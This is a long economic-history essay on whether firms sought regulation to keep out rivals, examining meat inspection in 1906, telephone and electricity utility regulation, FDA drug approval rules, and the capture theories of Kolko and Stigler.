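The packers had allies on the House agriculture committee, above all its chairman, James Wadsworth, a New York rancher. Thomas Wilson of Morris & Co., who spoke for the large packers at the committee's hearings, said they had no objection to as many inspectors as the government wanted, "provided we do not have to pay for them". But in testimony collected by the Cry Wolf Project, he questioned whether the Secretary of Agriculture should decide what was sanitary. He also warned that federal building rules might conflict with those of the state, the city and the insurers.

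Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* that the packers accepted the Beveridge amendment except for its inspection fee and its requirement that cans be dated. Wilson's testimony and the substitute from Wadsworth's committee suggest that they had other objections. The substitute removed both provisions, but it also gave packers broad rights to challenge inspectors' decisions in court.

The Leavenworth Times (1906) printed the quarrel that followed. Roosevelt wrote to Wadsworth on 14 June that the substitute doubtless suited the packers, "who object to a thorough inspection". Wadsworth replied that the packers had insisted on a rigid law because "their life depends upon it". Cattle raisers also wanted the government to pay for inspection, but The Oregonian (1906) quoted their spokesman as saying that if this caused trouble "we will pay any cost", because the scandal had undone years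 of work on export markets.

The committee later dropped the court clause, but the House refused to compromise on the fee or the dates, and Beveridge conceded both. Roosevelt signed the Meat Inspection Act on 30 June. It made inspection compulsory for almost all meat sold across state lines and gave the Secretary of Agriculture the power over sanitation that Wilson had questioned.

### Who paid for the inspectors

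The packers' main success was getting taxpayers to pay for inspection. Roosevelt had argued for charging the packers a fee, because Congress could otherwise defeat the law by voting too little money for inspectors. The Act partly met this concern with a permanent appropriation of $3 million a year, compared with a previous peak of $800,000.

Packers would have paid the fee on each animal killed, so their total bill would have risen with output. Roosevelt put the fee at no more than 8 cents an animal. Farrington's figures imply that inspection actually cost about 4 cents an animal, since the government spent $2.16 million in the year to June 1907 and inspectors passed some 53 million animals in 1907. The Chicago packers killed about 60% of inspected animals in 1908, so a fee that covered the cost of inspection would have cost them about $1.3 million a year. They might have recovered some of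 it by charging more for meat or paying less for cattle.

Such a fee would not have given large packers an advantage, and it might even have helped small ones. At 8 cents an animal, a plant that killed 20 animals a day, 300 days a year, would have paid $480. The government was spending about $940 a year per inspection employee, so fees from the large plants would have had to make up the difference. The packers' opposition to the fee is therefore good evidence that they wanted to save money, but not that they wanted to keep out rivals.

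Public payment for inspection kept some small packers out of the interstate market. Once inspection was compulsory, a plant that could not get an inspector could not sell across state lines, and the Department of Agriculture had a limited budget. Newman cites reports in the *National Provisioner*, a trade magazine, that the department refused inspectors to firms too small to "warrant the expense". A right to buy inspection at cost would have let some of these firms stay in the interstate market.

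### What happened to small packers

Newman argues that the law drove out small packers by raising their costs, as well as through the shortage of inspectors. The sanitary rules forced older plants to rebuild and to buy separate machinery for products they had made on the same equipment, such as pure lard and lard mixed with other fats. These costs were largely fixed, and the large packers had newer plants that needed fewer changes. Small firms that came under inspection also began to lose condemned animals. According to Newman, the number of interstate meatpackers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. He also reports an industry estimate that the law added three to five cents a pound to the price of meat, or about a quarter of the total.

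Other counts are hard to square with such a collapse:

| Source | What it counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newman | Interstate meatpackers | 923 (1906) | 300 (1910) |
| Farrington | Plants under federal inspection | 163 (year to June 1906) | 708 (year to June 1907) |
| Kolko | All companies in the industry | 100 (1899, as an index) | 152 (1909) |

Many of the inspected plants had previously sold across state lines without inspection, so the increase in their number does not show that new firms entered. But at least 708 plants were under inspection a year after the law passed. If Newman's figure is right, more than half of them left interstate trade in the next three years, unless he is counting firms and Farrington is counting plants, since one firm could own several plants. Kolko's figure covers ten years, seven of them before the law, so it cannot isolate the law's effect.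 It also includes companies that sold within one state, so it could still count a packer who gave up interstate trade but stayed in business.

That exemption was large. In 1907 butchers outside the federal system killed nearly 5 million cattle, compared with 7.6 million killed under federal inspection. Farrington describes an eastern city with 275 slaughterhouses that had no federal inspection, where three former butchers inspected the meat. A butcher at one of the larger ones said people brought animals there because federal inspectors would condemn the sick ones. The law gave local butchers a cost advantage over the big packers, who had to destroy diseased animals. But a consumer campaigner quoted by Farrington said many shoppers refused meat without the federal stamp, so local butchers may have lost some customers.

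Defenders of the law say it restored buyers' trust, which would have helped every inspected packer. The evidence for this is better after 1891 than after 1906. Exports fell from $115 million in 1906 to $68 million in 1914, and recovered only when European governments began buying for the First World War. Newman blames *The Jungle* for the fall, but rising meat prices at home probably contributed.

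The Chicago packers' share of inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919, which fits Newman's account, though war orders also favoured large suppliers. The law was still in force in 1929, but their share had fallen to 58% as grocery chains bought directly from small firms and refrigerated trucks let packers move closer to the farms. The law probably pushed some small packers out of interstate trade, but nobody has shown how many.

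### What the packers wanted

The packers opposed a federal livestock agency in 1884, but by 1906 they had supported government inspection for more than fifteen years. They therefore only partly meet the four-part test's requirement of early opposition, and their support came before Sinclair's novel, which in the popular story forced them to accept inspection. Their later support is clear from the minutes of August 1906, which record loud applause when the Secretary of Agriculture promised them "the most rigid and severe inspection on the face of the earth".

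Wilson's testimony is the best evidence that the big packers wanted to exclude rivals. He told the House committee that small firms had "a tremendous advantage" because they lost no condemned animals and had no inspection expenses, and he asked Congress to bring them under the same rules. Kolko concludes that the big packers liked regulation, especially when it affected their small competitors. But a packer who had to destroy sick cattle would object to competing with one who sold them, whether or not he wanted to put that competitor out of business. Farrington, a government veterinarian, made the same complaint two years later. The packers also did not ask for a minimum plant size or for automatic approval of existing plants, either of which would have been clearer evidence that they wanted to exclude rivals.

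The evidence that the packers shaped a law they could no longer stop is much stronger than the evidence that they wanted it to keep out rivals. Their sales had fallen, and the Senate had already passed a stricter bill. Newman believes that the law ruined small packers, but he writes that the large ones never actively lobbied for a government-enforced cartel in 1906. Few private letters about the packers' motives have come to light. Kolko prints part of one from the financier George Perkins to the banker J. P. Morgan. Perkins expected the law to be "of very great advantage" because it would give the packers a government certificate to use all over the world. The printed part does not mention their competitors.

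## Telephone and electricity companies, 1894 to 1921

Unlike the meatpackers, the leaders of the telephone and electricity industries openly called competition wasteful and offered to accept regulation in its place.

### Vail and the telephone monopoly

Alexander Graham Bell's two main telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Until then the Bell company had a legal monopoly and resisted attempts to regulate its prices. When Indiana capped telephone rents at $3 a month in 1885, Bell's local company fought the law in court, lost, and began closing exchanges. The legislature repealed the cap in 1889.

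Once the patents expired, thousands of independent companies entered the business, many of them in small towns and farming districts that Bell had not served. Wallsten (2007), in *Telecommunications Regulation in U.S. States*, cites research showing that the number of telephones grew by 6.3% a year between 1885 and 1894. Over the next decade it grew by 20 to 30% a year, and prices fell by nearly half. By 1907 the independents had about 3 million telephones, roughly half the national total, and more subscribers than Bell in the Midwest.

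In 1907 Theodore Vail, who had managed the Bell business in the 1880s, returned as president of its parent company, AT&T. He argued that a telephone was useful only if it could reach other telephones, so one company should run the whole system. In his annual report for that year, he accepted that public control should then replace competition. He saw no serious objection to such control if it was "independent, intelligent, considerate, thorough and just".

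Meanwhile AT&T was buying independent telephone companies and refusing long-distance connections to many that competed with it. In 1909 it bought control of Western Union, the telegraph company. By 1913 the Justice Department had sued over AT&T's purchases in the Pacific Northwest, and the Postmaster General wanted the government to own the telephones.

AT&T settled in December 1913 with a letter from its vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, to the Attorney General. In the letter, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T promised to sell its Western Union shares, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independents use its long-distance lines. It did not promise to connect local calls between competing exchanges, so a shopkeeper in a town with two exchanges might still have to pay for two telephones to take calls from every customer.

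The commitment still allowed AT&T to buy companies that did not compete with it. From 1917 the Justice Department also let it buy a competitor if it sold an equal number of telephones to an independent company elsewhere. These swaps could leave each side with a local monopoly.

The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 let telephone companies merge without risk of antitrust prosecution if the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the railroads' regulator, approved. Many independents supported the act because AT&T was the most likely buyer for their businesses. By 1934 the ICC had approved 271 of AT&T's 274 applications. AT&T's Bell System had nearly four-fifths of American telephones by then, and most of the remaining independents served places where it did not compete.

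AT&T therefore meets the first two parts of the four-part test, early opposition and later support. Vail's report is also good evidence of purpose, because he offered to accept regulation as a substitute for competition. Regulation's effect on rivals is harder to establish, because most independents that disappeared were bought out, and Bell had begun buying them before most states regulated telephones.

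State law was also less protective than Vail might have wished. AT&T surveyed the state commissions in 1911 and 1913, and Wallsten turned the company's descriptions into data. By 1913 about 40 states had a commission with authority over telephones, but only 15 of those states and the District of Columbia required a new company to obtain an entry certificate.

Wallsten combined the surveys with census figures for 1902, 1907 and 1912, when the country averaged about six telephones per 100 people. A state that had regulated telephones for ten years had about three fewer per 100 people than his model would otherwise predict. States where companies needed the regulator's approval to merge had about three more, perhaps because the rule slowed Bell's purchases. The first result was not consistently significant once he included a measure of competition. Still, the two results suggest that telephone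 adoption depended partly on whether a commission restrained the incumbent or let it grow.

### Insull and the electricity companies

In electricity, the idea of regulation came from Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago Edison. In June 1898, as president of the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body, he proposed giving one company "exclusive control of a given territory". In return, public bodies would set its charges at cost plus a reasonable profit. *The Insull Speech of 1898* (Bradley, 2010) reprints the passage on public control.

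Insull argued mainly that a secure territory would lower a company's cost of capital. Suppose a company spends $1 million on a plant and sells 5 million kilowatt-hours a year. If investors want 8% because a rival may appear, capital costs 1.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. If they accept 5% because the company's territory is secure, the cost falls to 1 cent. If two companies each build such a plant and split the same sales, capital at 8% costs 3.2 cents. The average price of electricity in 1902 was 3.36 cents per kilowatt-hour, so differences of this size would have mattered to customers.

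In the speech, Insull spoke only of control "by commission or otherwise", and he wanted franchises that would preserve "municipal control". State commissions became central to his plan after that, though later accounts often say he proposed them in the speech.

According to McDonald (1958), in *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions*, the call for public control shocked Insull's contemporaries. Bradley (1996), in *The Origins of Political Electricity*, adds that most executives preferred to keep dealing with the cities, though this had its own risks. A company needed a city franchise to run wires along the streets. Franchises lasted for a fixed term, and the city could grant others to competitors. In 1907 some 45 firms had the legal right to supply electricity in Chicago. Promoters there had set up at least one dummy company, hoping Insull would buy its franchise.

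City officials could exploit this system too. *Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012) mentions many stories of cities that threatened to admit a competitor unless the existing company paid bribes. Many states also let cities set new rates on their own when a contract expired. *Regime Change and Corruption* (Troesken, 2006) describes city regulation of gas and electricity companies as burdensome by the early twentieth century.

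A city could also build its own power plant. The number of city-owned electricity systems rose from just over 100 in 1890 to 1,534 in 1910. Most were in small towns, and even in 1922 they served only 13% of the population. But they paid little tax and could often charge less than a private company. In 1907 a committee under Insull warned the association that the waste caused by competition would lead the public to demand city ownership. The association endorsed state regulation as the lesser evil.

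Most of the industry, then, supported regulation largely to prevent something worse. But Insull later said that if state regulation failed, he would prefer city ownership to competing franchises, which suggests that he wanted above all to end competition.

Also in 1907, the National Civic Federation, which brought together business leaders, unions and academics, recommended legal monopolies under public regulation. The economist John Commons, who had worked with Insull on the federation's report, drafted Wisconsin's 1907 utility law, which became a model for other states. By 1915, 33 states had commissions with power to regulate electricity.

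Others besides the companies wanted these laws. *American Antimonopoly and the Rise of Regulated Industries Law* (Novak 2023) places the laws in a broad popular movement against private monopoly. The economist Henry Carter Adams argued in 1887 that the choice was between a monopoly outside the law and one "established by law and managed in the interests of the public". Reformers like Adams could support the same commission as Insull for a different reason.

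### Exclusive territories

An exclusive territory keeps out rivals more completely than a compliance cost does. A new bakery with a better oven can pay for a $10,000 audit and still undercut its competitors, but a new electricity company cannot enter an exclusive territory, however efficient it is. The law excludes the company without raising its costs, so an exemption from compliance costs would not help it.

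The Wisconsin law protected existing companies by replacing their fixed-term franchises with open-ended ones, which a city could end only by buying the company's assets. It also required newcomers to obtain an entry certificate. Such a requirement could be strict. Under a ruling quoted in *Production and Distribution of Electric Energy* (1961), a second company might be needed only if the first was "incapable of providing adequate service". As in trucking, an offer of lower prices would not have been enough. According to the same article, regulated utilities could agree to divide territory between them, which antitrust law forbids in other industries, though a few states still permitted competition.

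In exchange, the company gave up control of its prices, so the value of the bargain depended on the commission. Bradley reports that commissions approved about 90% of requests for higher rates in 1917, when wartime inflation would have justified many of them. Insull himself soon complained that state regulation in Illinois was in crisis.

### Jarrell's test

In 1978 the economist Gregg Jarrell tested whether states created commissions to restrain electricity monopolies or because utilities wanted protection from competition. His paper, *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry*, compared states that began regulating utilities between 1912 and 1917 with those that began later. If the aim was to restrain monopolies, states with expensive electricity should have regulated first, and their prices should then have fallen. If utilities wanted protection, states where competition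 had already lowered prices should have regulated first, and their prices should then have risen.

In 1912, utilities in the states that regulated early charged 46% less than those in the states that regulated late, earned 38% less gross profit and produced 23% more. The first states to regulate were therefore those where customers were already doing well. Geddes, in *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation*, reports that the subsequent change to state regulation was associated with a 25% increase in average prices and a 40% increase in average profits.

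The price increase is probably relative to other states, since the average national price fell from 2.48 cents in 1912 to 1.97 cents in 1917, and Lyon and Wilson describe Jarrell as finding that prices "fell more slowly" under regulation. For example, if the price fell from 4 cents to 3 in one state and from 2 cents to just under 1.9 in another, customers in the second state would pay less than before, but about 25% more than the 1.5 cents they would pay if their price had fallen in proportion to the first state's.

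Jarrell's result fits Insull's stated wish to end competition, but unusually low prices in 1912 might have risen towards the average without any commission. The early group also seems to have remained cheaper than the late group. If its prices started 46% lower and then rose by 25% relative to the late group's, they were still about a third lower in 1917.

Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, argues that utilities wanted protection from city officials more than they wanted monopoly profits. Once a company has built a power station, it cannot move it. The city can then cut the rate to little more than the cost of fuel, and the company will keep running the station because it would lose more by closing it. Neufeld found that the timing of state laws fits this explanation better than the monopoly-profit one. Knittel (2006), in *The Adoption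 of State Electricity Regulation*, found that states adopted regulation sooner where generating capacity was short and few homes had electricity, which suggests that they were partly responding to the needs of households.

Giberson, in *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, likes Neufeld's account but asks why protection from cities required a monopoly. A state could have protected several competing companies from bribery and broken contracts.

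Both explanations are consistent with higher prices, but they imply different levels of investment. Companies should have built more capacity if commissions gave them confidence that they would recover their money, and less if commissions let them use monopoly power to raise prices and restrict sales. Lyon and Wilson found in census data from 1902 to 1937 that private utilities expanded more slowly under state regulation. They estimated that capacity in the average regulated state would have been 75% higher in 1937 without regulation.

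The size of that estimate is uncertain. Lyon and Wilson found no statistically significant effect in their simplest model, and the larger effects came from fast-growing states such as California. A single connected system may also need less spare capacity than several separate ones. But they found that output grew more slowly too, which a lower need for spare capacity does not explain.

Hausman and Neufeld (2002), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, found by contrast that output was higher in regulated states. They also tested Insull's promise about the cost of capital, using company bonds from 1910 to 1919, and found that state regulation reduced borrowing costs only slightly. Overall, the evidence leans towards Jarrell's view that regulation favoured producers, but it does not show reliably how much customers lost.

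### Was one network cheaper?

The best defence of exclusive territories is that electricity and telephones, unlike trucking and airlines, were *natural monopolies*, markets that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. Two sets of poles and wires on a street cost nearly twice as much as one. If a law keeps out a second company and a commission makes the first pass on the saving, customers gain.

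For electricity, the evidence that one network was cheaper is fairly strong. Alternating current let large power stations serve distant towns, and generating costs fell as stations grew, according to census figures for 1917. The most efficient stations produced at least 200,000 megawatt-hours a year, enough for about a third of the people in an average state. This is evidence that large stations were cheaper, and a single local network avoided the cost of duplicate wires. Neither advantage required one company to own both the stations and the network, although companies at the time usually did.

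Bradley objects that a natural monopoly should not need a law to protect it, because the larger company could undercut any newcomer. But a newcomer might run wires along the most profitable streets before it failed or sold out, and customers could end up paying for both networks.

But companies could sometimes compete without building a second network. Jarrell found many cases in which a city granted a competing franchise and nobody built duplicate facilities. In one, the newcomer signed up the existing company's customers at lower rates, then offered either to sell that company the contracts or to buy its plant. The economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1968 that companies can compete for the right to be the only supplier. A city could have held such a contest whenever a franchise expired, but Wisconsin's franchises had no expiry date. The difficulty with such contests, as Neufeld describes,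 is that a company that may lose its franchise in ten years will hesitate to build a power station that lasts for thirty.

The case for a single network was weaker for local telephones. Operators connected calls by hand, and this work became more complicated as an exchange grew, which could raise the cost per subscriber. The main benefit of a single system was that everyone could call everyone else. Much of the growth after 1894 came from independents in places Bell had neglected, so that growth doesn't show that two exchanges in one town were a good idea. But Wallsten found more telephones per head in states where Bell and the independents were more evenly matched, although this result was significant in only some of his models.

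Requiring competing companies to connect each other's calls could also have given customers the benefit of a single system without a single owner. Carlton and Picker consider regulators better suited than antitrust courts to enforce such a requirement. By 1913, more than half of the commissions in AT&T's survey had the power to order companies to connect their lines. In 1921, Congress instead made it easier for AT&T to buy its competitors.

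## Drug makers and the approval of medicines, 1938 to 1992

Before 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without first showing it to the government. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, officials had to prove that a label was false, and from 1912 they also had to prove that the seller meant to cheat. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) gives the example of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that a former shirt salesman promoted for diabetes. The government showed the court death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found for the salesman.

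Under *approval before sale*, a seller must give a regulator evidence about the product and wait for permission to sell it. Any company may apply, so the rule restricts competition less than the exclusive territories that electricity companies obtained. But testing a drug costs about the same whether it later sells well or badly, so much of the expense is a fixed compliance cost. Some proposals to license AI models would work in a similar way.

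### Five years of resistance

A bill to replace the 1906 Act reached the Senate in June 1933. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, describes a "swelling tide of protest" in the drug trade's journals and meetings. He was a law professor who had helped draft the bill, and he admits he was a biased judge.

According to Cavers, the bill's opponents tried to narrow it because they knew that Congress would eventually pass some law. They also feared defeating it outright, because customers might conclude that the industry could not withstand regulation. The Proprietary Association, which represented makers of non-prescription medicines, hired a former professor of advertising to vet its members' advertisements. Time reported that members hoped this would impress Congress.

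Companies with high standards stood to gain from a law that forced their competitors to meet the same standards. Cavers thought their fear of new burdens outweighed this gain, although important parts of the trade would have backed a much milder bill. If he is right, few manufacturers in the 1930s saw regulation as a way to keep out rivals.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Congress added approval before sale to its pending drug bill only after these deaths, so manufacturers' earlier protests were about other provisions, such as controls on labels and advertising.

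The 1938 Act required a company to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. The FDA had at most 180 days to refuse, and if it did nothing the company could start selling.

### Kefauver and thalidomide

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) summarises one of the main complaints, that companies made small changes to existing drugs, patented the results, and used exaggerated claims to sell them to doctors at high prices. A former medical director of a drug company told the senators that the industry's problem was that "they market so many of their failures".

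Kefauver wanted companies to prove that new drugs worked. He also wanted to make them license their patents to competitors after three years, in return for a royalty. The manufacturers fought hardest against the patent clause, and the Senate Judiciary Committee removed it.

Thalidomide, a German sleeping pill, then made it almost certain that Congress would pass a law. The drug had caused thousands of birth defects in Western Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had used the 1938 law to keep it off the American market, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use. In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments without a dissenting vote.

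Companies now had to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug did what they claimed. A controlled trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, so that researchers do not credit the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway. Companies also had to submit their plans for human trials, which the FDA could change or stop. A company could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had failed to answer within 180 days.

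Under pressure, the manufacturers accepted a requirement to prove that their drugs worked, and they kept their patents. Their fight over patents shows that they wanted patent law to protect them from competitors, but it doesn't show that they wanted the FDA to do the same.

### Peltzman's count of missing drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman studied how the 1962 law affected the supply of new drugs. He counted new chemical entities, drugs with an active ingredient nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

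Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the amendments by fitting a model to data from 1948 to 1962. The model predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors, and the number of drugs companies had already introduced. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

The fall in new drugs would have been good for patients if the missing drugs had been useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors and patients would abandon a drug once they learned that it did not work. But the new chemical entities of 1960 to 1962 had on average 8.3% of their markets one year after introduction, and the same share after four years. He concluded that the law had prevented little waste and cost consumers a net $330 million to $400 million a year in lost benefits, equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10% on prescriptions.

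The law also protected drugs already on sale, because fewer new ones arrived to compete with them. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports Peltzman's estimate that the resulting higher prices cost consumers $50 million a year. Companies also turned towards larger markets, as one would expect if each drug had a higher fixed cost to recover. The average market that gained an important new drug made up 1.8% of all prescriptions before the law and 3.5% afterwards.

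### Objections to Peltzman

The economist Milton Friedman publicised Peltzman's study in Newsweek, but an essay on the Cato Institute's website describes the policy community's reception of such work as "exceedingly chilly". Economists also criticised the study, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), whose comment, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, appeared in the same journal.

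The most serious objection is to his assumption that people learn from experience whether a drug works. Many patients recover without treatment, or feel better because they expect to, so patients can keep buying a useless drug for years. This is the reason for requiring controlled trials. If buyers cannot tell whether a drug works, steady market shares are weak evidence of whether drugs worked.

Peltzman partly anticipated this by looking at expert buyers and reviewers. Hospital committees were slow to buy the new drugs of 1960 to 1962, but after four years these drugs had 12% of hospital sales in their categories, close to their 14% share elsewhere. The American Medical Association's reviews are less favourable to his case. On his deliberately strict reading, the reviewers doubted whether 8 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 worked, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. He replied that little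 money was wasted on such drugs, and that the drugs the reviewers criticised had been losing market share anyway.

How much of the decline the law caused is also uncertain. New chemical entities had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, and Peltzman's model, which rests on 15 years of data, predicted a recovery that did not happen. Chemists may have run out of easy discoveries, or thalidomide may have made companies more cautious. Comparing the United States with Britain helps separate the law's effect from these causes, since British companies faced both problems. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. Relative to Britain, American introductions therefore fell by 54%, somewhat less than the 66% shortfall in Peltzman's model for the later period. The law's effect still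 looks large, and the comparison would understate it because Britain had begun its own safety reviews by then.

Peltzman's main estimate also leaves out most of the products that disappeared. Introductions of other new drugs, mostly combinations of existing ingredients, fell from 298 a year to 94, and he assumed that this neither helped nor hurt consumers. But the American Medical Association's reviewers were especially critical of combinations, so the law may have saved the most money by reducing their number.

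### What the public gained

The 1962 law also applied to drugs introduced since 1938. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed about 3,400 of them and judged more than 1,000 ineffective. That is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's view that useless drugs were a trivial problem. Meadows quotes Steven Galson, then head of the FDA's drug centre, who credits the law with making the well-controlled study the standard of evidence. Doctors everywhere can use the results of such studies, but companies would have had less reason to pay for them if persuasive advertising had been enough to sell a drug.

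Approval also prevents injuries. Thalidomide is the best-known example, although Kelsey kept it off the market under the 1938 law, before the 1962 amendments. Peltzman's estimate of the costs and benefits excludes safety, which he discussed in a longer study. Even if the estimate had included safety, eight years of data would be a poor guide to the value of preventing a rare disaster.

### Small firms and large ones

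A fall in the number of new drugs does not show that large firms gained at the expense of small ones. To test whether they did, Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated how FDA regulation affected firms with different research budgets. He used British trends in research productivity as a control, to separate the effect of American rules from any general difficulty in finding new drugs.

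Thomas found that smaller American firms suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest firms' productivity declined only moderately, and they apparently benefited overall because weaker competition increased their sales. Hypothetically, a large firm that launches eight drugs instead of ten can still earn more if its small rivals launch two instead of ten.

This is better evidence of exclusion than the counts of meatpackers, because Thomas compared firms by size and had a control. But it measures only research, and a small firm that stopped finding new drugs might have stayed in business by selling old ones. The British control is also imperfect because, as Peltzman points out, most new British drugs came from firms with large American sales, so the American law probably discouraged some British research too.

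### Protection without capture

Large firms also got their drugs approved faster. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, shows mathematically that a regulator with no preference for any firm could produce the same pattern, so faster approval is not enough to show that large firms had captured the FDA.

He argues that approving a dangerous drug damages the regulator's reputation for protecting the public, and that a later recall does not repair it. The regulator therefore has a reason to wait for more evidence, while patients and companies press it to hurry. It approves a drug when the estimated danger falls below a threshold, which equals the benefit of approval minus the value of waiting to learn more. When the regulator knows less about a drug, it can learn more by waiting, so the threshold is stricter.

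A firm that has submitted many drugs is more familiar to the regulator, which therefore starts each review with less uncertainty. In Carpenter's model, the uncertainty left after *t* years of review is

S(t) = 1 / (1/v + t/σ²)

where v is the uncertainty at the start and σ² is the amount of random noise in the trial results. Suppose σ² is 1, and v is 2 for an unknown firm and 1.2 for a familiar one. Uncertainty falls to 0.5 after 18 months for the unknown firm and after 14 months for the familiar one, even if their drugs are equally safe. Up to a point, a familiar firm can get faster approval than an unknown one even when its own safety record is below average.

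Firms that are first to treat a disease have a separate advantage, which is faster approval. Patients with no treatment press hardest for approval, and each new drug leaves fewer of them. If the first drug cures 60 of every 100 patients, an equally good second drug can cure only 24 of the 40 who remain. The regulator gains less by approving the second drug, so it takes longer to do so. Carpenter and his co-authors give the example of AZT, which the FDA approved in 1987 as the first AIDS drug. Until 1992, later AIDS drugs took longer to win approval, although some were arguably better.

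Large firms benefit from both effects because they submit more drugs and tend to enter new markets earlier. They can also survive a delay that might ruin a start-up with a single product.

In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (2004), Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues tested the theory on 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, including drugs the FDA had not approved. Familiarity and early entry accounted for up to 70% of the large firms' advantage in approval times, and familiarity alone for 30 to 55%. Measures of political influence, such as lobbying budgets, had no consistent effect.

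These results weaken the case for capture but do not rule it out. Zucker (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, accepts that favourable treatment of early entrants can come from capture as well as from pressure by patients. A firm might also have helped shape the law without having any influence over individual reviews. Carpenter's model takes the flow of applications as given, so it leaves out the drugs that small firms never developed because testing cost too much.

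### From opposing fees to backing them

In the 1980s drug makers opposed proposals to charge them for drug reviews, regarding the fees as a tax that would not make the FDA any faster. They changed their position when Congress offered better terms in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which reserved the fees for drug reviews. In return, the FDA committed to targets for review times. The FDA could then increase its reviewing staff by 60%, and by 2002 its target for reviewing new-drug applications was ten months.

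The bargain made commercial sense even if it had no effect on rivals. The fee for a full application was $100,000 in the first year. A company whose patented drug would earn $10 million a month could recover that by getting approval a few hours earlier.

Critics of the fees worry more about lax review than about rivals being kept out. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that many critics think the industry's financial influence has let unsafe drugs reach the market, while patient groups and investors still complain that the FDA is too slow.

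A flat fee weighs more heavily on small firms, but the 1992 law halved it for companies with fewer than 500 employees and no drug yet on the market, and let them pay a year later. Faster reviews should also help small firms most, if Carpenter is right about how much delay hurts them. Mary Olson, an economist whom Carpenter and colleagues cite, found in 1999 that large firms' advantage in approval times had recently disappeared. The one reform that drug makers clearly came to support therefore probably lowered a barrier to entry. The evidence that approval held back small firms is much stronger than any evidence that large firms supported it for that reason.

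## How economists and historians explained the pattern, 1963 to 1987

Until the 1960s, most American historians described the regulation of 1900 to 1916 as a victory of reformers over big business. In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), Gabriel Kolko argued instead that the leaders of the largest firms had wanted federal regulation and had mostly got the kind they wanted. Around 1900, bankers had merged hundreds of companies into giants such as U.S. Steel, expecting them to control prices. But new competitors kept appearing, and the giants lost market share. In Kolko's account, executives then turned to the federal government for the stability that mergers and price agreements had failed to provide, and for protection from hostile state legislatures.

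Some of Kolko's better evidence comes from Elbert Gary, the chairman of U.S. Steel, who told a House committee in 1911 that he would welcome a public authority that could tell his company what prices it might charge. But the committee was investigating U.S. Steel at the time, and the Justice Department sued to break the company up that October, so Gary had reason to prefer a regulator to a judge. Kolko's other evidence came largely from railroads and meatpackers, which did more to shape laws than to start them. His thesis also does not explain why some industries got helpful laws and others did not.

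### Stigler's market for regulation

Many economists had assumed that governments regulate because the public wants a remedy for inefficient or unfair markets. *Theories of Economic Regulation* (Posner, 1974) calls this the "public interest" theory. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler proposed instead that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He treated regulation as something that industries obtain from political parties in exchange for votes and money.

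According to Stigler, an industry may want four favours from the state:

- a cash subsidy;
- control over the entry of new rivals;
- help against substitutes, or for products that people use alongside its own;
- price-fixing with the force of law.

Butter producers sought the third kind of favour when they campaigned against margarine. *Extending the economic theory of regulation to the form of policy* (Rasmusen and Zupan, 1991) describes a heavy federal tax on coloured margarine that lasted until 1950, and state laws that made restaurants post signs saying they used it.

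Stigler argued that an industry will usually prefer government control of entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that share it. In Rasmusen and Zupan's example, a monopolist makes a product for $2 a unit and sells it for $6. If anyone may enter, competition drives the price down to $2 and profits to zero. If the government then pays every seller $1 a unit, competition drives the price down to $1 and profits are still zero. If the government keeps out new firms instead, the monopolist can go on charging $6.

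Stigler also had to explain why voters put up with this. Suppose a quota on oil imports earns ten refiners $100 million a year and costs 50 million drivers $150 million. Each refiner gains $10 million, and each driver loses $3. If a driver spent an hour finding out how her congressman had voted, her time would be worth more than the $3. The refiners can pay for lobbyists and campaign contributions, and ten firms can agree on how to split the expense more easily than 50 million drivers can. A congressman who opposes the quota therefore gains few votes and may face a well-funded opponent.

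Stigler expected small firms to do better under regulation than in an open market, because they have votes and allies in Congress. For example, when the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%.

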